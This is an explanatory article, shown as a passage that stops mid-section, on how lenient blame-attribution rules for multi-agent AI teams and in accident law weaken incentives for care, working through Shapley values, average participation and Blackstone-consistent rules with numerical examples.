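# Assigning Too Little Blame: How Lenient Attribution Rules Affect Incentives for Safe Behaviour

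## What assigning too little blame means

Blame attribution is the division of responsibility for a bad outcome among the agents who caused it. Courts do this when several defendants have injured one person, and engineers do it when a group of AI programs fails at a joint task. Some rules deliberately assign less blame than the loss would justify, most often so that nobody bears more than they should. However, an agent who expects little blame for carelessness may have little reason to be careful. Economists have studied this problem in liability law since about 1980. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several such rules for teams of AI decision-makers and notes the same problem.

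### A loss of 100

Suppose a company has its software maintained by two AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. A coding agent writes each change, and a reviewing agent checks it before it goes live. One change goes wrong and costs the company $100,000. The coding agent alone could have avoided $60,000 of the loss by writing better code, even if the reviewing agent had been just as careless. The reviewing agent alone could have avoided $20,000 by catching some of what it let through. If both had done their best, there would have been no loss.

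The two separate figures add up to 80, so at least 20 of the loss could have been avoided only if both agents had improved. Perhaps the coding agent should have left a warning about a risky setting, and the reviewing agent should have looked for warnings. Neither step would have prevented anything without the other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe such situations with a multi-agent Markov decision process. In this model several agents choose actions step by step, and their joint action earns a reward and moves the world, with some probability, into a new state. All the agents share the one reward. They choose at the same moment, though a modeller can represent agents that take turns by giving one of them nothing to do while the other moves. Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The expected return J of a joint policy is the total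 reward to expect from it, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. At least one joint policy has the highest possible J, and the loss is the distance from there to what the agents did:

Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual conduct)

The repairable loss of a group S asks how much better things would have gone if only the members of S had acted as well as possible:

Δ_S = J(S at its best, everyone else as they were) − J(actual conduct)

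In the software case, Δ_S is 60 for the coding agent, 20 for the reviewing agent and 100 for the pair, which equals Δ. The 2021 paper calls Δ "inefficiency" and Δ_S "marginal inefficiency". Both quantities compare policies rather than single runs, so an agent's recklessness adds to the loss even if it caused no damage in a given run.

### Two ways to divide it

The simplest rule, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the loss it could have avoided alone. The coding agent is blamed for 60 and the reviewing agent for 20. The rule assigns the remaining 20 to neither agent, since neither could have avoided it alone.

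The same rule, marginal contribution, can also assign far more total blame than the loss. In one of the 2021 paper's simulations, four agents move along a graph with an upper and a lower level. They earn a reward at each step if enough of them choose the lower level, but all four always choose the upper. If one agent on the lower level is enough, each of the four could have prevented the entire loss alone, so the rule assigns each of them blame for all of it. If at least two are needed, no agent could have helped alone, so the rule assigns no blame.

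The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, deals with joint effects by averaging. Imagine that the agents switch to their best conduct one after another, and credit each with the improvement that its switch adds. That improvement depends on who went before, so the rule takes the average over all possible orders. Two agents have only two orders:

| Order of switching | Coding agent adds | Reviewing agent adds |
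|---|---|---|
| Coding agent first | 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Reviewing agent first | 100 − 20 = 80 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

The blame now adds up to 100. Compared with marginal contribution, each agent has taken on half of the 20 that nobody answered for before. For n agents the general formula is

blame of i = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (Δ_{S with i} − Δ_S)

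where the factor in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Engineers run into the problem with one-at-a-time tests when they debug AI agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns an agent's recorded work from a chosen step to find out which step caused a failure. Suppose a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong. If the engineer leaves one step wrong and varies the other, each step in turn looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2 when the true total is 1. If the engineer lets the other step vary as well, each looks irrelevant and the total is near 0. The Shapley value assigns half the effect to each step. Shah tested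 this on an artificial example with a known total effect of 0.91, and the estimate assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that mattered and almost nothing to a third that did not.

### What "too little" can refer to

In one sense, a rule assigns too little blame if its total is less than the loss. Marginal contribution does this in the software case, where it assigns 80 out of 100. Average participation, the rule proposed in the 2021 paper, generally does so by design.

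A different complaint is that a particular agent gets less than it deserves. That needs a standard of desert, and people disagree about the standard. Someone who takes the Shapley value as the fair division will find that marginal contribution lets the coding agent off with 60 when it should bear 70. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, work with quite another standard. They built a collection of 220 failed runs of AI systems, with expert labels for the component at fault. Under their labelling rule, if one component makes a mistake and a later one has the job of catching it and does not, the whole failure goes to the later one. By that standard a reviewing agent that could have saved the run bears everything, and a Shapley share of 30 would be much too low. (The fit with the software case is loose, since the reviewing agent there could have saved only 20.)

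Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a collision between two drivers. One runs a stop sign but could not have prevented the collision. The other keeps to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. A standard based only on outcomes puts more blame on the law-abiding driver, while a standard based on duties puts more on the one who ran the sign. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues take the outcome-based view and present it as a complement to the duty-based one.

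What an agent gains by being more careful depends on its marginal penalty, the amount by which its blame falls when its own conduct reduces the loss by one unit. Neither the total nor the fairness of the shares determines this gain. If the marginal penalty is less than one, the agent is blamed for less than the harm its carelessness adds, and this is the shortfall that directly affects incentives.

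Suppose the coding agent takes a little more care and the loss drops from 100 to 90, while the reviewing agent behaves as before. Under marginal contribution, the coding agent's blame drops from 60 to 50. Its blame is the gap between the best it could have achieved and what it did achieve. Taking more care doesn't change the best it could have achieved, so each unit of improvement reduces its blame by one unit. The rule therefore has a marginal penalty of one, even though it leaves 20 of the loss unassigned.

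Under the Shapley value, how far the coding agent's blame falls when it corrects a fault depends on whether the reviewing agent could have caught that fault. Suppose the correction reduces the loss by 10, to 90, of which the coding agent could have saved 50 alone. If the reviewing agent could never have caught the corrected fault, it could still have saved 20 of the remaining 90. The coding agent's blame is then the average of 50 and 70 (90 − 20), which is 60, and it has fallen by the full 10. If the reviewing agent could have caught the fault, it could have saved only 10 of the remaining 90. The coding agent's blame is then the average of 50 and 80, which is 65, so it has fallen by only 5, and the reviewing agent's blame has fallen by the other 5. A rule that assigns the whole loss can therefore give an agent only half the marginal penalty. It can even raise an agent's blame after the agent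 improves. Every rule that assigns the whole loss, treats equal agents equally and assigns no blame to agents that made no difference does this in some cases.

The effect of leniency therefore depends largely on its form. If a rule subtracts a flat 10 from marginal-contribution scores of 60 and 20, leaving 50 and 10, each unit of extra care still reduces blame by one unit, at least until the score reaches zero. If the rule instead halves the scores, to 30 and 10, each unit of extra care reduces blame by only half a unit. The overall level of blame may still affect other decisions, such as whether a company uses a coding agent at all.

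### Attribution, sanction and compensation

All of these figures are scores, and a score alone doesn't change anyone's conduct. Attribution assigns the score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts. Attribution is difficult in itself. On the failed runs that Chen and colleagues collected, a method with access to the complete record identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time.

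A sanction is whatever the agent, or someone answerable for it, suffers because of the score, such as a fine, a lost contract or a lower reward in training. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), accountability controls an agent through its awareness that someone may hold it to account and impose a sanction. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a strategic choice in which an agent weighs something it wants, such as a short travel time, against the penalty it might bear for a collision. Without the penalty, the agent has only the travel time to consider, however high the score. A partial sanction has the same effect as a partial score. If the coding agent's developer pays 50 cents for each dollar of blame, a marginal penalty of one in blame becomes one half in money.

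Compensation is what the victim receives, and it can be complete even when the sanction is zero. The company's insurer might pay the full 100 while an auditor attributes 70 to the coding agent and 30 to the reviewing agent, and the firms that built the two agents might never learn of it. Courts also treat sanction and compensation separately. An English court can order one wrongdoer to reimburse another for everything the other has paid the victim, which shifts the whole burden between them without changing what the victim receives.

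### The same question in law and machine learning

In tort law, the law of wrongful injury, this problem is called apportionment. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), the judges of the UK Supreme Court considered both how strongly each party's act had contributed to the harm and how blameworthy it was, and they accepted that no apportionment is demonstrably correct. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, sets out a more explicit procedure that apportions first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that these two steps amount to a weighted Shapley value, in which the parties need not count equally. Tort law also uses a test related to marginal contribution, the but-for test, to determine whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Lando and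 Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, point out that this test limits how much an injurer can owe.

In machine learning, this problem is called credit assignment. It arises when a team of agents earns one reward and the training procedure must decide whose behaviour to reinforce. *COSAC* (2026) notes that a single team reward does not determine each agent's share when agents act in sequence. The simplest answer is to give every agent the same reward, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) observes that this updates all of them as if they had contributed equally. That paper instead compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent, while *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values. These methods compare an agent's presence with its absence, whereas Δ_S compares an agent with itself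 at its best. Still, lawyers and engineers both start from one joint result, ask how it would have changed if one party's part had been different, and need some convention for whatever depended on several parties at once.

### The claim in Appendix F.2

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the incentive problem in Appendix F.2 of their 2021 paper. They had adjusted their rules so that uncertainty about what the agents did would never raise anyone's blame, a requirement they call Blackstone consistency. In their experiments, the adjusted rules assigned too little blame. They write that under-blaming "has its own adverse effects" and name one, "incentivizing bad behaviors, since the agents receive reduced penalties". They see an apparent trade-off between protecting agents from unjust blame and giving them a reason to behave well.

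If sanctions follow blame, the claim is clearly right for the most lenient rule possible, which assigns zero blame to every agent. This rule gives nobody a reason to improve, yet it has every desirable property on the paper's main list except full allocation, the requirement that blame add up to the loss. For less lenient rules, the argument must also show that less blame means a smaller marginal penalty, and the appendix does not show this.

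The paper also doesn't test the claim, which it makes in a single paragraph. The experiments calculate how much blame each rule assigns to agents whose policies are already fixed. One agent does learn, in a simulation where it can overrule a partner's moves, but it learns from the shared reward, not from the blame it receives.

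## How a smaller penalty weakens the reason to take care

The claim that too little blame leads to carelessness is easiest to check with a single agent, because nobody can then dispute whose conduct caused the harm. Economists usually study the question through accident law, where an injurer decides how much to spend on precautions before knowing whether an accident will happen. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the basic model.

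### One agent and one penalty

An agent spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm H. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best amount of care, counting everyone's costs, minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·H

An agent that pays for all the harm minimises the same sum, so it chooses the best amount of care. Now suppose that it bears only a fraction k of the harm, because a rule reduces its blame or because the sanction covers only part of the blame. It then minimises

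x + k·p(x)·H

At the minimum, a tiny increase in care neither raises nor lowers the agent's cost, so the derivative with respect to x is zero:

1 + k·p′(x)·H = 0, which gives −p′(x)·H = 1/k

The left side of the last equation is the harm that one more dollar of care would prevent. When k is 1, the agent stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. When k is 0.5, it stops while another dollar would still prevent two dollars of harm, and when k is 0.1, it stops while another dollar would still prevent ten. The fraction k is this agent's marginal penalty, since each unit of expected harm that the agent prevents reduces its expected blame by k.

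For illustration, suppose p(x) = e^(−x) and H = 100. The condition becomes 100k·e^(−x) = 1, so the agent spends ln(100k) on care and the expected harm is 1/k.

| Fraction of harm borne (k) | Care | Expected harm | Total cost | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1 | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 2 | 5.91 | 4.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 12.30 | 3.30 |

Halving the penalty doubles the expected harm but raises the total cost by only 0.31, because the agent also saves 0.69 on care. Cutting the penalty to a tenth more than doubles the total cost. A mild reduction to k = 0.9 raises the total cost by less than 0.01, because the agent gives up its least useful care first, and that care was barely worth taking. At k = 0.01 or below, the agent takes no care and the expected harm is 100.

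The agent's expected penalty is k times 1/k, which is 1 in every row. This result is specific to the chosen p(x), but it shows why the amount of blame handed out is a poor guide to whether a rule is working. The lenient rule imposes a smaller penalty per accident, but more accidents happen under it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced performance monotonicity, the requirement that an agent's blame never rise when the agent improves the joint result, to motivate agents to improve. The requirement does not prevent the problem in the table, because it restricts only the direction in which blame changes. A rule that assigned each agent a tenth of its marginal contribution would satisfy it with a marginal penalty of only 0.1.

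### Precautions that an agent takes or leaves

Many precautions are all-or-nothing. Suppose the developer of a coding agent can have it run a full set of tests before each release. The tests cost 6 and prevent 10 of expected harm, so they are worth running. They save the developer 10k in expected penalties, so it will pay for them only if 10k is more than 6, or k is above 0.6.

Reducing k from 1 to 0.7 therefore has no effect on the tests. Reducing it from 0.61 to 0.59 ends them, which saves the developer 6 and raises the expected harm to others by 10. The effect of a small cut in blame depends on where it starts. A reform that reduces penalties without changing anyone's conduct does not prove that penalties are useless, because they may still be above the level at which the precaution pays for itself.

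An agent drops a precaution once k falls below the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. If a precaution costs 9.50 and prevents 10 in harm, the agent drops it once k falls below 0.95, but this wastes only 0.50. The agent would keep a precaution that prevents the same harm at a cost of 1 until k falls below 0.1. The decline in the table is gradual because the agent has many small precautions to choose from and drops them one after another.

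### When less blame leaves care unchanged

A fixed credit, like the flat 10 taken off marginal-contribution scores, leaves the marginal penalty at one. An agent that is penalised for all the harm it does but gets a credit of 10 each year, whatever happens, chooses the same x as it would without the credit. A deduction that applies only after an accident weakens the reason to take care. Forgiving the first 10 of a harm of 100 leaves a penalty of 90, which has the same effect as k = 0.9.

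The credit can also reduce care if blame can't go below zero, as in the 2021 paper. Suppose a rule subtracts 5 from the expected harm in the example and assigns zero blame once the expected harm is 5 or less. The agent stops at a care level of 3.00, where its blame reaches zero, rather than the 4.61 it would choose without the floor.

Courts make a similar deduction when they excuse an injurer from harm that care could not have prevented. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, discusses *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), in which the defendant had taken inadequate measures against floods, but the flood that came was so severe that proper measures would have failed too. Excusing the defendant from that harm doesn't weaken the reason to build flood defences, since better defences would not have reduced it. The reason would weaken if the defendant were also excused from harm caused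 by moderate floods, which proper defences would have held back.

An agent can be made to pay for part of a harm even when nobody can tell whether its carelessness or bad luck caused it. Suppose a harm of 100 has a 3% chance of happening anyway, and an agent's carelessness raises the chance to 5%. *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (van Velthoven and van Wijck, 2009) analyses a rule under which the agent pays in proportion to its share of the risk. That share is two fifths, so the agent pays 40 if the harm occurs. Its expected payment is 5% of 40, or 2, which equals the expected harm its carelessness adds (2% of 100). The agent therefore has the full incentive to take care, even though it pays for less than half of any harm that occurs.

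This works only because a careful agent pays nothing. If the agent had to pay 40 after every accident, whether or not it had been careful, its expected payment would be 2 when careless and 1.2 when careful. Care would save it 0.8 instead of 2, and k would be 0.4.

Scaling down all blame by the same factor is harmless if avoiding blame is the agent's only goal. Suppose a reviewing agent has an hour of computing time for each software change and can't use the time for anything else. It spends the hour on whichever checks reduce its expected blame most, and halving every score doesn't change which checks those are. But if the agent gains something by finishing early, halving the scores makes that gain larger relative to the blame it risks, so it may skip some checks. Halving blame for security faults alone would also lead the agent to spend more of its time checking for other faults.

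Shavell explains that under a negligence rule, damages can fall somewhat below the harm without reducing care. Under this rule, which is more common than strict liability, an injurer pays only if its care fell short of a standard set by the court. An injurer just below the standard may owe the full harm, while one that meets it owes nothing. This jump in liability gives injurers a reason to meet the standard even when damages are somewhat reduced. Strict liability has no such jump, because an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

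If the standard is set at 4.61, the best level of care in the example, damages could fall by more than 60% with no effect on care. An agent that meets the standard spends 4.61 and pays no damages. An agent that falls short does best by spending ln(100k), as in the table, and its cost including damages is ln(100k) + 1. At k = 0.5 that comes to 4.91, so meeting the standard is still cheaper. The two costs are equal when k is about 0.37. If k fell just below that, care would drop abruptly to about 3.6 and expected harm would rise from 1 to about 2.7.

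Whether real negligence rules have this jump depends on how courts treat causation. Ben-Shahar retells the legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a stadium whose fence should be 10 feet high. The owner builds it 9 feet high, and a ball flies over and hurts someone. As Ben-Shahar describes the common law, the owner is liable only if the ball crossed between 9 and 10 feet, since a higher ball would have cleared a proper fence too. Under this rule, a fence an inch too low exposes the owner to very little liability, so the jump disappears.

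Without the jump, the protection disappears. In the numerical example, the agent would pay k times the harm it caused beyond the 1 that remains under proper care. Any k below 1 would then reduce its care to ln(100k), as under strict liability. Shavell assumes liability for all the harm because courts often lack the information to work out how much of it proper care would have prevented. Under a negligence rule, courts can therefore be more lenient without reducing care where they are less able to work this out.

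Courts also misjudge how careful an injurer was. An injurer who fears being wrongly found negligent may take more care than is worthwhile. Shavell notes that damages below the harm may then lead to better conduct than full damages would.

An agent may have reasons to be careful apart from blame. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners knew the risk at each restaurant, a careless one would lose customers, and restaurants would take proper care without any liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so the threat of liability is needed to make it take care. The k in the model should therefore include everything the agent loses when harm occurs or when its customers expect harm, not just its formal blame.

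### Other ways for the penalty to shrink

A rule that formally assigns full blame can still leave an agent with a low k. Several agents may share the loss, or an agent may be unable to pay. Even a single agent who can pay may escape part of the penalty.

The simplest reason for a low expected penalty is that the harm may go undetected or never be traced to the agent. If the agent pays for the full harm but only a quarter of the time, its expected penalty is a quarter of the harm, so k is 0.25. The usual remedy is to multiply the penalty by one over the chance of having to pay it. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a 25% chance of punishment, which would call for a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue on these grounds that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the harm, only if the injurer had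 a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell explains that a firm that dumps toxic waste at night would then pay punitive damages, while one that does harm in plain sight would not.

The same problem arises with AI systems. Chen and colleagues tested a method that found the right component 65.9% of the time. If a developer paid for the full harm when the method succeeded and nothing when it failed, k would average about 0.66. Penalties of about one and a half times the harm would make up the difference, provided that the developer's level of care did not affect the method's chance of success.

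Caps on damages can lower k much more than the number of capped cases would suggest. Suppose nine accidents in ten cause harm of 20 and the tenth causes harm of 820, for an average of 100. A cap of 120 affects only one case in ten, but it lowers the average payment to 30, so k for preventing accidents is 0.3. The agent also gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the harm from the worst accidents from 820 to 200, because it pays 120 either way.

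Shavell contrasts caps with a rule under which the injurer always pays the average harm for its level of care. That rule is just as imprecise in individual cases, but it gives the right incentive. Courts sometimes leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as the profits a shop loses after a fire, because they find them too speculative. This treats those harms as zero, and Shavell suggests that a rough estimate may be better.

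A threshold of proof can reduce k to zero. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Ben-Shahar considers a manufacturer with 40% of the market for a dangerous product, where nobody can tell whose product injured which victim. The chance that this manufacturer caused any particular injury is 40%, so it always escapes liability and has no incentive to take care. Legal scholars call such cases "recurring misses". If a single competitor has the other 60% of the market, it pays for every injury. Total damages then equal total harm, but the smaller firm pays for none of the harm it causes.

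These reductions multiply when they occur together. If a harm comes to light 70% of the time, the court counts 70% of it, and an insurer or employer leaves the agent to bear 70% of the result, then k is about 0.34. The software tests in the earlier example needed a k above 0.6, so they would continue under any one of these reductions but not under all three.

### How often, as well as how carefully

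Besides choosing how careful to be, the agent chooses how often to do the risky thing, which economists call its activity level. *Sharing Residual Liability* credits the distinction to Shavell and Polinsky, who both published on it in 1980. In its example, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

Suppose each row of the table describes one job, and the agent decides which jobs to take. A job is worth doing if its benefit exceeds the lowest possible total cost, 5.61. But the agent compares the benefit with its own cost, shown in the last column. At k = 0.5 it accepts any job with a benefit above 4.91, although each one costs 5.91 in total. At k = 0.1 it accepts any job with a benefit above 3.30, although each one costs 12.30 in total. A low penalty leads the agent to take more jobs and makes each job more dangerous.

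For a business, the effect works through prices. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who have to pay for injuries to pedestrians raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and people take fewer rides. If the drivers don't have to pay, fares stay low and people take too many rides. By the same reasoning, a company that sells work done by AI agents would charge less and sell more if it had to pay for only part of the harm they did.

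Negligence rules do a poor job of limiting how much of a risky activity people do, even when damages cover the full harm. Shavell describes motorists who always drive with due care and so never pay for the accidents that still happen. They decide how far to drive based on their own enjoyment and may set out "on a mere whim", although every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. In the numerical example, an agent that meets the standard bears a cost of 4.61 for each job, while the full cost is 5.61. Reducing damages to half the harm would not change its care or the number of jobs it does, because it was already paying no damages.

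The effect of the fixed credit described earlier also depends on whether it applies per year or per job. A credit of 10 a year doesn't make any one job more attractive, though it might persuade a company to enter the business. A credit for each job lowers the cost of every job, which encourages the agent to take more of them. Excusing an agent from harm that no care could prevent has the same effect if the harm would not have happened without the job.

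Some precautions, like activity, fall outside a negligence standard. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't observe this, so it can't include it in the standard, and a driver who meets the standard in every visible respect gains nothing in court by checking more often. A penalty that depends on the harm itself gives the driver a reason to make the extra checks, and reducing the penalty weakens that reason.

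Charging the injurer for the entire harm can leave victims with too little reason to limit their own exposure to risk. A pedestrian who takes due care when crossing and expects full compensation has no financial reason to walk less along dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on injurers' and victims' levels of care can give both the right incentives for care and activity. In his later survey, he adds that if victims' activity matters, the best damages under strict liability may well be less than the harm, because victims who bear some of their own losses have a reason to reduce their exposure.

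## The case for assigning less blame when the evidence is uncertain

The usual reason for assigning less than the whole loss is fairness to the agents. An auditor rarely knows exactly what each agent did, and if the auditor guesses, some agents will take the blame for things they did not do. Supporters of cautious rules think this is worse than leaving part of the loss unassigned. The best-known version of this idea comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". He was writing about evidence of serious crimes, and criminal courts apply a similar principle when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

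Supporters can add that blaming the wrong agent often involves two mistakes. If blame must add up to the loss, blaming one agent too much means blaming another too little. Leaving some blame unassigned also means blaming the responsible agent too little, but it doesn't unjustly blame anyone else for that share. Unjust blame can also weaken incentives, since an agent that expects blame however it behaves gains less by being careful.

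### Blackstone consistency

Triantafyllou and colleagues turned the principle into a formal requirement. They assume that the auditor knows the task and its rewards but not the agents' exact policies. For each state, the auditor has a set of plausible action probabilities, which might come from confidence intervals around observed behaviour. The true policy is somewhere in the set. A cautious rule is Blackstone-consistent with an ordinary rule if, for every agent and every such set,

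blame under uncertainty ≤ blame the ordinary rule would assign with full knowledge

The protection is only as good as the ordinary rule it is based on. If marginal contribution assigns the same loss to several agents, its cautious version may do so too when the evidence is good.

The requirement is also stricter than Blackstone's ratio, which permits one unjust conviction if avoiding it would let more than ten guilty people go free. Blackstone consistency permits no unjust blame, however much of the loss goes unassigned. In practice, auditors can't rule out every mistake, and Triantafyllou and colleagues allow a weaker version in which the true policy is in the set only with high probability. That probability works like a standard of proof. Raising it from 90% to 99% widens the set, which protects more innocent agents and leaves more of the loss unassigned.

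### The lowest blame compatible with the evidence

To avoid blaming an agent more than it deserves, the auditor can work out the agent's blame under every plausible account of what happened and assign the lowest figure. The true account is one of these, so the lowest figure can't be more than the agent's true blame.

Suppose the software failure again cost 100, but the logs are incomplete and consistent with two accounts. In account A, which uses the earlier figures, most of the fault is in the code. In account B, the code was better and the review was worse.

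| | Coding agent alone could have avoided | Reviewing agent alone could have avoided | Shapley value, coding agent | Shapley value, reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Account B | 30 | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| Lowest blame | | | 35 | 30 |

The cautious Shapley value assigns 65 in total and leaves 35 unassigned, although the auditor knows that the two agents caused the whole loss. If account A is true, the reviewing agent gets the right amount of blame and the coding agent gets half of what it should. An auditor who wrongly guessed account B would blame the coding agent just as little, and would also blame the reviewing agent for 35 too much.

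The 2021 paper includes a less cautious method that calculates everyone's blame from the plausible joint policy with the best expected result. This keeps the total blame from exceeding the true loss, but an individual agent can still be blamed too much. Both accounts in the table have a loss of 100, so the method could use either one and over-blame an agent by 35.

Finding the lowest blame exactly is hard when there are many plausible policies, so Triantafyllou and colleagues used a shortcut in their experiments. For each group in the Shapley formula, they took the worst plausible result after the agent switched to its best conduct and subtracted the best plausible result before the switch, even if the two results came from different policies. This estimate never exceeds the true blame, but it can be lower than the agent's blame under every plausible policy. Even with the shortcut, the cautious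 Shapley value took about 92 seconds to compute in one simulation with four agents, compared with about 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value.

### Rules that assign less even with full knowledge

Two rules in the 2021 paper leave some of the loss unassigned even when the auditor knows everything. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without charging any group more than its repairable loss:

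maximise the total blame, subject to: blame of S ≤ Δ_S for every group S

No group is then blamed for more than its members could have prevented. In the original software case, the rule assigns 60 to the coding agent and 20 to the reviewing agent, for a total of 80, which is below the pair's limit of 100.

These are the same scores as under marginal contribution, but the two rules differ when several agents could each have prevented the same loss. If each of four agents could have prevented all of it, marginal contribution assigns four times the loss in total, while max-efficient rationality assigns it once but doesn't determine how to divide it among the four. Splitting the loss equally and putting it all on one agent both satisfy the limits, so the auditor needs an extra rule to choose a division.

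Average participation looks at every possible group of agents. It splits the group's repairable loss equally among its pivotal members and then averages over the groups. An agent is pivotal if its switch to its best conduct would improve the result for at least one group. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 groups, leaving out the empty one, so a pivotal agent's blame is

blame of i = 1/(2^n − 1) × sum over all groups S containing i of [ Δ_S / number of pivotal agents in S ]

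An agent that is not pivotal gets zero. Both agents in the software case are pivotal, and there are three groups:

| Group | Repairable loss | Coding agent's part | Reviewing agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Reviewing agent alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 36.7 | 23.3 |

A rule that is lenient overall can still be harsher on one agent than another lenient rule would be. Average participation assigns 60 in total blame, compared with 80 under max-efficient rationality, but it assigns more to the reviewing agent. That agent receives 23.3, although it could have avoided only 20 alone.

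### How much average participation rewards care

The 2021 paper gives no figure for the marginal penalty of average participation, but one follows from the formula. Suppose agent i improves its conduct and the loss falls by d, while everyone else behaves as before. For any group containing i, the repairable loss is the difference between the actual loss and the loss if every member of the group did its best. The second loss doesn't depend on what i actually did, so the group's repairable loss falls by exactly d. Groups without i don't affect i's blame.

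If all n agents are pivotal and remain so, a group of size k passes on d/k of this fall to agent i. There are C(n−1, k−1) groups of size k that contain i, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Since C(n−1, k−1)/k = C(n, k)/n, the total fall in i's blame is

d/(2^n − 1) × [C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n)]/n = d/n

Under average participation, the marginal penalty is 1/n for a team of n agents. When the coding agent in a team of two reduces the loss by 10, its blame falls by 5, from 36.7 to 31.7, whether or not the reviewing agent could have caught the fault. Under the Shapley value, its blame would fall by 10 or by 5, depending on the fault. Average participation therefore gives a steadier but weaker incentive, which weakens further as the team grows. If sanctions equal blame, a developer who would pay for software tests only at a marginal penalty above 0.6 drops them under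 average participation with two agents, where the penalty is 0.5. The developer keeps them under max-efficient rationality, where the coding agent's marginal penalty in this case is 1.

The figure of 1/n holds only while the same agents remain pivotal. Suppose the coding agent could have avoided a loss of 100 by itself, and the reviewing agent could have caught a fault that caused 10 of that loss. The coding agent's blame is (100 + 50)/3, or 50. If the coding agent corrects that fault, the loss drops to 90 and the reviewing agent is no longer pivotal. The coding agent then no longer shares the blame for the pair, so its own blame rises to (90 + 90)/3, or 60, even though it reduced the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore claim only a weaker form of performance monotonicity for this rule, one that compares cases with the same pivotal agents.

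A team can also reduce its blame by adding agents that do nothing. An agent that works alone and causes a loss of 100 gets blame of 100. If the formula includes a second agent that could have made no difference, the culprit's blame drops to (100 + 100)/3, or about 67, because the average now includes the bystander's repairable loss of zero. As more bystanders are added, the culprit's blame approaches 50. An auditor who uses average participation should therefore decide which agents to include before applying the formula.

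### When several agents must act together

The coordination experiment in the 2021 paper uses the graph described earlier, where all four agents stay on the upper level. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earns a reward if the weights of those on the lower level add up to at least a threshold. Triantafyllou and colleagues set this threshold at 1, 7, 9 or 10. Any group of agents could therefore have avoided either the whole loss or none of it. The total blame under average participation is the fraction of the 15 groups that could have avoided the loss.

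| Threshold | Fewest agents needed | Groups that could have avoided the loss | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2/15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the total blame as a multiple of the loss.

When all four agents are needed to prevent the loss, average participation assigns each of them blame for one sixtieth of it, so that is all each would save if they changed their conduct together and prevented it. The marginal penalty of 1/4 doesn't help, because it rewards an agent for improving the result on its own, which no agent can do here. Max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution give the agents no reason to coordinate.

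*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a strategy to prevent it. In one of its examples, a president authorises a launch and at least one officer decides not to turn the key. No single agent is responsible for the outcome under this definition. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a responsibility gap.

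A supporter of cautious rules could accept the gap because none of the four agents on the graph could have helped by acting differently alone. This defence depends on the view that an agent should answer only for what it could have changed alone, not on uncertainty, since the auditor knows exactly what everyone did. Someone may care about protecting the innocent without holding that view.

### How caution performed as the evidence got worse

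Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules under uncertainty in two simulations, the graph and a grid on which one agent can overrule another. In this version of the graph, the team earned a reward when it was evenly split between the two levels. Otherwise, the agents moved to the less crowded level with probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The auditor had only an estimate of each agent's behaviour, with a random error up to a set maximum. If the maximum was 0.05, the estimate for an agent with a true probability of 0.6 could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

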